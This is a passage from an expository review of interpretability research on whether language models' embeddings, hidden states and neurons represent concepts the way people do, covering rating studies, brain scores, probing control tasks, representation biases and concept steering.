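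Comparing ratings one scale at a time can miss differences in how properties combine. Pasta and roses both smell strongly, but people consider pasta more like noodles because of how it looks and tastes. Xu, Peng and colleagues therefore also calculated distances between words from all the scales of one type together, and compared the models' distances with people's. For the two OpenAI models, agreement was only slightly lower for the senses than for general properties, but much lower for action. For the two Google models, it was much lower for both the senses and action.

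GPT-4 and Gemini had learned from images as well as text, and matched people better on scales related to vision. This supports the view that text alone leaves out part of what people know from experience. But GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many ways besides images, so the comparison can't isolate their effect. The study also relied on the models' answers, not their activations. A model could contain information about how people use their hands and still fail to express it on a five-point or seven-point scale.

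*The Grounding Gap* shows how much the apparent match between models and human concepts can depend on the task, even for current models. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) gave 21 language models the names of abstract concepts, such as "justice", and asked for four properties or situations that come to mind for each, as psychologists had done with people. Another model sorted the answers into four types: sensory experiences and actions, feelings and other inner states, social content, and purely verbal associations. The researchers then compared the models with people on how often each type came up for each of 293 words.

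The best model had an average correlation of 0.38 with people, while two groups of people would correlate at an estimated 0.97. GPT-5.4 reached 0.30, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both reached 0.26. The models produced more verbal associations than people and fewer properties about emotions and inner states. Larger models were not reliably better, and the models resembled one another much more than they resembled people. When two of the researchers sorted some of the answers by hand, the correlations changed by only about 0.01, so the automatic sorting doesn't explain the gap.

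Chlapanis and colleagues also had the models rate 751 nouns on 14 scales, including color, taste and emotion. The best model was only about 0.1 below the human level, and larger models did better. The models could therefore recognize the emotional side of a word when asked, but they rarely mentioned it when listing its properties. A study that used only the ratings would have concluded that models are close to people on abstract concepts, the opposite of what the property lists suggest.

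### Brain recordings

Brain recordings seem to avoid the dependence on a task, since a person can just listen to a story. Researchers usually train a regression to predict brain activity from a model's vectors, then test it on words or sentences left out of the training data. The correlation between predicted and measured activity is called the "brain score".

Hidden states have a clear advantage over static vectors here because they can represent the same word differently depending on the story. They can also do better for single concepts. LLaMA 3 outperformed fastText in the work of Xu, Zhang and colleagues, although only LLaMA 3 received definitions.

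The main criticism of brain scores is that vectors can predict brain activity well without a human-like organization of concepts. A regression can give each coordinate any weight, so it can extract the useful information from vectors whose overall geometry is quite unlike the brain's. Similarly, a probe can predict concreteness from a layer where cosine similarity works badly.

In *Do LLMs Encode Human-Aligned Representations of Semantic Concreteness?*, Yao, Duan and colleagues (2026) used regression to predict brain scans from the hidden states of Gemma 2 and Qwen3. Both models scored about 0.56 on one dataset, and they scored 0.47 and 0.45 on another. Yao and colleagues then set to zero the MLP neurons that contributed most to predicting concreteness. In Gemma, this lowered the correlation with people's concreteness ratings from 0.47 to 0.19, while zeroing random neurons lowered it only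 to 0.42. But the brain score in the angular gyrus, a region involved in concrete concepts, fell by only 0.042 in Gemma and 0.010 in Qwen3. Zeroing random neurons raised these scores slightly, so the concreteness neurons do seem to contribute something. Still, Gemma lost much of its match with human concreteness ratings while its brain score hardly changed. One reason could be that Yao and colleagues retrained the regression afterwards, which let it use whatever information remained.

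Hong, Shao and Feng (2026), in *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, examined more than the overall score. They recorded the brain activity of one Mandarin speaker telling eight stories and of 22 people listening to recordings of them. Twenty other people rated the 766 nouns and verbs in the stories on ten dimensions, including movement, space, emotion, and animacy (how much a word has to do with living things). Five language models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, rated the same words.

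The researchers first used the ratings to estimate the part of the speaker's brain activity that followed a given dimension, such as emotion. They then used this estimate to predict the listeners' activity. To isolate meaning, they subtracted the variance that the sounds of the speech could explain. They also ran a control with random ratings for the same words, which kept their timing but removed their meaning.

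By the usual standard, the models' ratings were as good as people's. Both did better than random ratings, and they did not differ significantly in how much they explained. They were also about equally good at predicting how much each listener understood, explaining 34% to 38% of the differences between listeners.

The pattern across dimensions and brain regions was less similar. A classifier that used both where and when the ratings predicted brain activity could distinguish the human ratings from those of every model. Larger models were closer to people overall, but for emotion they overlapped no more with people than smaller models did. The differences were largest for animacy, emotion and social content. Hong and colleagues conclude that models share only part of the structure that speakers and listeners have in common.

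These results differ from those in the rating study by Xu, Peng and colleagues, where the largest gap was in movement and the models did well on most of the scales that included emotion. Part of the difference may arise because Hong and colleagues counted a model as diverging from people when its ratings explained brain activity that the human ratings did not. All five models diverged in this way on emotion. Because the additional activity was in human brains, the models' emotion ratings may have captured something real that the average of 20 raters missed. Hong and colleagues also used only one speaker, had every word rated out of context, and didn't examine the models' hidden states or neurons.

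## Does geometry show what a model represents?

*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) uses the example of a paper map of Toronto to explain why carrying information is not enough for representation. The map carries information about the city's streets and also about the ink the printer had in stock, which a chemist could learn about from the map. It represents the streets but not the ink, because a visitor uses it to get around and does nothing that depends on the ink.

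Researchers who compare models with human ratings choose the words, the human data and the measure of similarity, and then find a pattern in the model's numbers. Skeptics object that the model may not use the pattern the researchers find. This objection applies to neurons as much as to embeddings, and a higher correlation with human ratings doesn't show that the model uses the pattern.

### Harding's three conditions

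Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned this worry into something researchers can test. On this account, a model's activations represent a property, such as whether a noun is singular or plural, if they meet three conditions:

- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the model uses this information to perform a task.
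- Misrepresentation: the activations can, at least in principle, get the property wrong for a particular input.

Harding took these conditions from the philosophy of cognitive science and treats them as building blocks for a theory, not as a strict definition.

To test for information, a researcher trains a probe to predict the property from the activations. The amount of information is

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

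where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property Z before seeing the activations h, and H(Z|h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If half of the nouns are singular, the initial uncertainty is 1 bit. A probe that is always 90% confident, and is right 90% of the time, leaves 0.47 bits. The activations then carry at least 0.53 bits of information, and possibly more, since a better probe might find more.

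Testing whether a model uses a property requires changing its activations. The researcher edits them so that probes can no longer tell singular from plural, leaves everything else as it was, and checks whether the model does worse at its task. In one of Harding's examples, BERT fills the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us" and correctly gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave". If the edit makes the two about equally likely, BERT was probably using the number of the noun. But the activations may also carry the grammatical structure of the sentence, and if the edit damaged that as well, the change in BERT's answer is only weak evidence that it used number. Researchers therefore have to check that probes for other properties still make the same predictions. Harding acknowledges that this standard is demanding and that experiments will only approximate it.

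Suppose BERT wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it misrepresents "waltzes" as a verb. A researcher could edit the activations until probes classify the word as a noun. If BERT then accepts the sentence, the misrepresentation probably caused the error.

Philosophers disagree about how much of this is necessary. Yetman also requires information and a causal role in behavior, but drops misrepresentation. A map that is accurate only about the highways works perfectly for a driver who stays on them, so errors in a representation need not explain failures. Yetman also objects to tying representation to a single task, because a map of Toronto helps with any journey in the city. Other theories require less. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that if mental representation is a matter of carrying information, language models face no special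 barrier to representing the world. On the simplest version of such a theory, a successful probe would be enough to show that a model represents something, but a map would then also represent its ink, because it carries information about that too.

### Applying the conditions

Static word vectors meet the information condition, since they predict the sizes of animals and people's ratings of relatedness. But a chat model has no access to the fastText file, so it can't use that information. Word2vec does use its own vectors, to predict a word's neighbors. If a researcher erased from the vector for "cat" what distinguishes it from "car", and the program stopped predicting "purr", the vector would pass the test of use for word2vec. A vector could also misrepresent something, for instance if the one for "whale" made the program predict "gills". These results would be evidence only about word2vec,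 not about other models.

A chat model produces hidden states and may use them in later layers, but a researcher calculates the similarities between them. To compare "cat" with "dog", a researcher usually runs the model on one word or set of sentences, runs it again on the other, and computes the cosine between the resulting vectors. The model never has both vectors in the same run, and no layer computes that cosine. Later layers can only use what is in a single run, such as where a hidden state lies along certain directions, while the cosine combines all directions into one number. Rogue dimensions can make the cosine misleading because they can account for most of its value while hardly affecting the model's predictions.

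Expert neurons meet the information condition because the search selects them for how well they detect a concept. Whether the model uses them is untested, since Fedzechkina and colleagues did not try steering with them. Misrepresentation is harder to define here. Suppose an expert neuron for "cat" responds strongly to a sentence about dogs. This counts as an error in the neuron's score, but if the neuron's function is to signal pets, the response is correct. Researchers would have to examine the neuron's effect on later layers to determine its function.

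### Control tasks

Even the information condition is hard to test, because a flexible probe can learn the answers by itself. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. They also trained probes on a control task that randomly assigns each word one of the same 45 labels and keeps it in every sentence, so "cat" might always be labeled 17. A probe can succeed at this task only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the control task.

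| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 units learned the meaningless labels almost as well as the real ones, so its accuracy of 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity may be easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe memorize labels.

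One criticism of this method, from *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), is that a lookup table, with nothing to learn, would do well on a control task as long as most of the test words also occur in the training data. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the probe was applied to a model with random weights. Control accuracy therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe, so selectivity does not cleanly separate their effects. Researchers still rely on control tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents them as the baseline for probes, and Tikhomirova and Wulff used a similar correction when they compared layers.

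Plain cosine avoids this problem because it involves no training. The search for expert neurons does not, since it uses labels. Nobody seems to have run a control task on it, but a calculation suggests that somebody should. Take 100 sentences each about cats, justice, gravel and Tuesdays, and call these 400 sentences one concept. A neuron that detects cats perfectly and nothing else would rank the cat sentences at the top and scatter the other 300 among the 1,000 comparison sentences. Each cat sentence would contribute 1 to the average precision, and the others would contribute about 0.39 on average, which gives

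$$\frac{100 \times 1 + 300 \times 0.39}{400} \approx 0.54$$

This is above the threshold of 0.5 that gave the best match with people, so the neuron would count as an expert for a concept that doesn't exist. By the same arithmetic, a neuron that responds only to the word "fur" would count as an expert for "cat" if a quarter of the cat sentences mentioned fur and none of the comparison sentences did. A threshold of 0.6 would exclude both neurons.

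### Variance and importance

Most measures of similarity give more weight to whatever varies most in the activations. This makes sense if the features that vary most are also the ones that matter most to the model. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested this assumption on small networks, for which they knew exactly what each network had to compute. One network received 32 inputs, each 0 or 1, and had to report two features:

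$$f_{\text{easy}} = A, \qquad f_{\text{hard}} = (W + X + Y + Z) \bmod 2$$

In *Representation biases*, a follow-up paper, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe a network trained to report two features of its inputs, one easy and one hard. The easy feature copies one input. The hard feature is 1 if an odd number of four other inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. The trained network reported both features perfectly for inputs it had not seen. Each feature determined one output, so neither mattered more. But in the layer just before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the activations and the hard one only about 5%. The paper also discusses what this means for neuroscience.

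A simplified example shows the effect on cosine. Suppose the activations have two coordinates, 3 or −3 for the easy feature and 1 or −1 for the hard one. The items (3, 1) and (3, −1) differ only in the hard feature, and their cosine is (9 − 1)/10, or 0.8. The items (3, 1) and (−3, 1) differ only in the easy feature, and their cosine is −0.8. An observer would conclude that the network represents the first two items almost identically, although it gives different answers for them.

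Networks learn easy features earlier, which partly explains the gap. When the researchers trained the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but didn't close. There are also more ways to compute a hard feature, which can spread its traces over more directions. Frequency matters too. A feature present in 10% of the training examples took up less variance than an equally difficult one present in half of them. Transformers showed similar biases, but the easier feature wasn't always represented more strongly. Some image networks represented shape more strongly than color, even though color was easier to learn.

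This bias can distort comparisons of what different systems compute. In representational similarity analysis, a network trained on both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. In some cases, networks trained on the same hard features resembled one another less than they resembled networks trained on easy ones.

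If language models have the same bias, a model could match human similarity ratings mainly because both reflect a few simple features, such as whether a word refers to something concrete or alive. It could still differ from people in subtler ways that account for little variance. Iaia and colleagues' result for German nouns partly fits this, since removing concreteness reduced the agreement by about a fifth. A model could also share people's subtler distinctions but match their ratings poorly because irrelevant features dominate its geometry.

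Looking at single units does not solve the problem, because even the units in the small network that carried information about the hard feature tended to respond more to the easy one. A search for expert neurons could therefore miss a subtle concept that the model uses, because no single unit would distinguish sentences containing the concept from other sentences well enough.

Lampinen and colleagues also discuss an extreme case, homomorphic encryption, in which a computer calculates with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The intermediate results look like noise, but the answer is correct once decrypted. Language models are unlikely to work this way, but the example shows that a system can compute something that doesn't appear in its geometry at all.

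### A model's geometry and its answers

If a model uses the information in its geometry, the geometry should help predict the model's own answers. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2025) compared the geometry of open language models with their answers. The task was to choose which of two terms is closer in meaning to a third. At least 17 people had judged each of the 2,539 triplets, and the majority's choice counted as correct. For each layer of 32 models, the researchers checked which of the two terms had the higher cosine similarity to the third. In each model's best layer, that term was the majority's choice for 59% to 82% of the triplets, depending on the model. Individual people agreed with the majority 82% of the time, and guessing would agree half the time.

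The researchers also put the question in words to the instruction-tuned models, which have had extra training in following instructions.

| Instruction-tuned model | Accuracy of best layer | Accuracy of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.2, 1 billion | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3.2, 3 billion | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Qwen-2.5, 7 billion | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 0.82 | 0.82 |
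| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 0.82 | 0.83 |

The small models' geometry matched people about as well as the large models' geometry did, but the small models' answers were no better than guessing. Only 4% of the smallest Qwen model's answers were invalid, so formatting mistakes don't explain its score. In Harding's terms, these models carry the information without using it for this task. They may still use it to predict text, their main training task. Whether they represent word similarity therefore depends on whether one accepts Harding's view that representation is relative to a task.

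For the largest models, the two accuracies are almost the same, but this is limited evidence that the geometry and the answers are linked, because they could be right about different triplets. If both are right 80% of the time, they could agree on 60% to 100% of the triplets, and would agree on 68% if their errors were unrelated. Comparing them triplet by triplet would show how closely they are linked.

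Instruction tuning also changed the geometry of some models. The Qwen models' accuracy rose from about 0.66 to 0.79, which the researchers interpret as a move toward human judgments. Because the models saw each term without context, some of this gain could come from a change in a few coordinates with unusually large values.

The models sometimes disagreed with people in the same way. For the term "cat", most people chose "meow" over "rat", but the geometry of every model without instruction tuning favored "rat". Cats and rats are similar kinds of things, while meowing is something people associate with cats. The models were not clearly wrong, because the task did not specify which kind of closeness to use. The geometry was also a poor guide to how much people disagreed. The correlation between how clearly a model's vectors favored one term and how strongly people agreed on that term was less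 than 0.4.

Schiekiera and colleagues compared eight models' answers with the models' hidden states in more detail. They ran more than 17.5 million trials. In about 5 million of these, a model had to name five words that it associated with a cue, and in the rest it had to choose related words from a list of 16.

| Source of similarities | Average correlation with a model's hidden states |
|---|---|
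| Hidden states of the other seven models | 0.74 |
| The model's choices from lists | 0.43 |
| fastText | 0.20 |
| The model's free associations | 0.18 |
| BERT | 0.11 |

The free associations and the choices came from the same models, with about the same number of responses per word. Free association alone would suggest that a model's behavior is no more closely related to its hidden states than fastText is. Schiekiera and colleagues attribute the difference between the tasks to the data each provides. The lists in the choice task pair each cue once with every other word in the vocabulary. In free association, the model can answer with any word, so even related cues often share few responses. The difference between the tasks was largest for abstract categories such as feelings and smallest for plants, animals and food. A weak link between geometry and behavior can therefore result from the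 task used, just as a weak match with people can result from the readout.

Even the better task recovers only part of the geometry. The model's choices identified, on average, one of the five words closest to a given word in its hidden states, while the hidden states of the other models identified between two and three.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues (2021), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, found no reliable relation between the gender associations in word vectors and how systems built on those vectors treat people. A developer who lowers the bias score of a set of vectors therefore can't assume that the finished product has become fairer.

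### Detecting a concept and steering with it

Researchers can test more directly whether a direction matters by changing a model's activations along it. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared methods for detecting a concept in a text with methods for making a model write about it. They used 500 concepts and two of Google's Gemma 2 models. The simplest method, difference in means, subtracts the average hidden state of texts without the concept from the average for texts with it:

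$$w = \bar{h}_{\text{with}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without}}$$

The researchers detect the concept by taking the dot product of w with a new hidden state. They steer the model by adding a multiple of w to its hidden states as it generates text. Training the linear probe to classify labeled examples also produces a direction.

The detection score is the probability that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing would score 0.5. For steering, a language model rated each text from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, how well it followed the user's instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is low if any one of them is low.

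| Method | Detection (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Asking the model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by detection score | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The linear probe was among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the worst for steering the model's output. Choosing a sparse autoencoder's feature by how well it detected the concept, rather than by its published label, raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score. A direction that detects a concept therefore doesn't necessarily change what the model writes. A probe uses whatever separates its examples, which may include things that only tend to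 occur with the concept.

Counting words did almost as well at detection as the best methods that used hidden states. Wu and colleagues explain that language models wrote the texts, and word counts can exploit statistical biases in such texts. Fedzechkina and colleagues also used sentences written by a language model to search for expert neurons, so *AXBENCH* makes it more plausible that vocabulary accounts for part of their result.

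Steering can fail even when a model uses a direction, because the change to its activations may be too weak, or so strong that the text becomes incoherent. It can also succeed when the model doesn't normally use the direction, because a large change can have effects that don't otherwise occur. Harding's test is stricter because it removes information already in the activations and checks whether the model does worse. The results for probes may not apply to neurons, which worked well for steering in Shone and Dunlap's tests.

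Steering can also have side effects on other meanings. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, found that moving a word along one direction of meaning also shifts it along related ones, and that the shift is larger the closer the directions are. Simple geometry gives a reason to expect this. If u and v are two directions of length 1, moving a vector h by an amount α along u changes its position along v as well:

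$$(h + \alpha u)\cdot v = h \cdot v + \alpha\cos(u,v)$$

With a cosine of 0.5 between the two directions, moving a given distance along one also moves half that distance along the other. This overlap makes Harding's test harder, because the test requires an edit that changes one property and leaves the others alone. But it also supports using geometry as evidence of what a model represents, since the angle between two directions helps predict what an intervention will do.

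### The case for geometry

Those who think geometry shows what a model represents point out that separately trained models develop much the same structure. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) studied 23 language models from six families, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They put each of about 300 words into prompts such as "Thinking of the following concept: [word]." Five other prompts focused on the word's category, its sensory properties, a typical situation, feelings or general knowledge.

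For each model, the researchers made a table of the dot products between all the words' hidden states. They compared the tables with a measure called centered kernel alignment, or CKA. Apart from a correction for sample size, it is

$$\text{CKA}(K,L) = \frac{\langle K, L\rangle}{\sqrt{\langle K,K\rangle\,\langle L,L\rangle}}$$

where K and L are the two tables after centering, and ⟨K,L⟩ multiplies them cell by cell and adds up the results. CKA is thus a cosine between two tables, and a score of 1 means that they have the same pattern. At matching depths, most pairs of models scored above 0.7.

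The researchers then repeated the comparison with the words of the prompts scrambled, and also compared the language models with word2vec and GloVe. Agreement was lower in both cases. A score from the real prompts was higher than one from another condition in at least 91% of comparisons. The scrambled prompts contained the same words, so the agreement between models can't come only from recognizing individual words.

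Context also changed a word's hidden state in some of the same ways across the models. For each word, Hu and colleagues subtracted its hidden state in the neutral prompt from its hidden state in another prompt to measure how far and in what direction it had moved. They then used one model to predict movements in another. Suppose that in Qwen "violin" moves much like "cello" but not like "tax". To predict how "violin" moves in Llama, they would average the movements of other words in Llama, giving "cello" more weight than "tax". These predictions were consistently better than predictions with shuffled weights, so the similarities found in one model helped predict movements in another.

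No single direction accounted for more than about 15% of the variation in how words moved, so adding the same vector to every word can at best roughly imitate the effect of context. In models that scored higher on the knowledge test MMLU, words moved more like they did in Qwen2.5-32B, the most capable model, with a correlation of 0.78. The correlation between this similarity and model size was 0.31 and not statistically significant.

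This is good evidence that the geometry is not an accident of one training run, but it doesn't show that the models use it. They are all transformers trained on large collections of text, much of it from the web, so they could have acquired the same by-products. CKA also gives the most weight to directions with high variance, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that networks may look alike because the same simple or common features dominate all of them. The comparison with static vectors is also uneven, because word2vec and GloVe can't take the prompt into account.

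Other experiments suggest that models can use relations between concepts, which is what a similarity table measures. In a study Yetman describes, Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave a GPT model 60 examples of color codes with their names, all from one part of the spectrum, and asked it to name colors from another part. The right name was among its three most probable answers 34% of the time. The researchers then rotated the whole color space, so that each code went with a different name but the relations between colors stayed the same. The model scored 36% on the rotated colors, but only 13% when codes and names were paired at random. Memorized pairs of codes and names would not have helped with the rotated colors, so the model must have used the relations between colors. The researchers examined only the model's answers, so their results don't show which activations contain these relations.

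Defenders can also argue that correlation is the right place to start. If no reasonable probe can find a property in the activations, later layers probably have nothing there to use, whereas a successful probe shows researchers where to intervene. Lampinen and colleagues used regression to find the direction for each feature in their small network, then moved the activations along it. This reversed the network's answers about that feature without changing its answers about the other one, unless the shift was extremely large. The method worked even for the hard feature, which explained only about 5% of the variance, but they already knew the feature was there because they had designed the task. With a language model, researchers would have to guess which features to look for.
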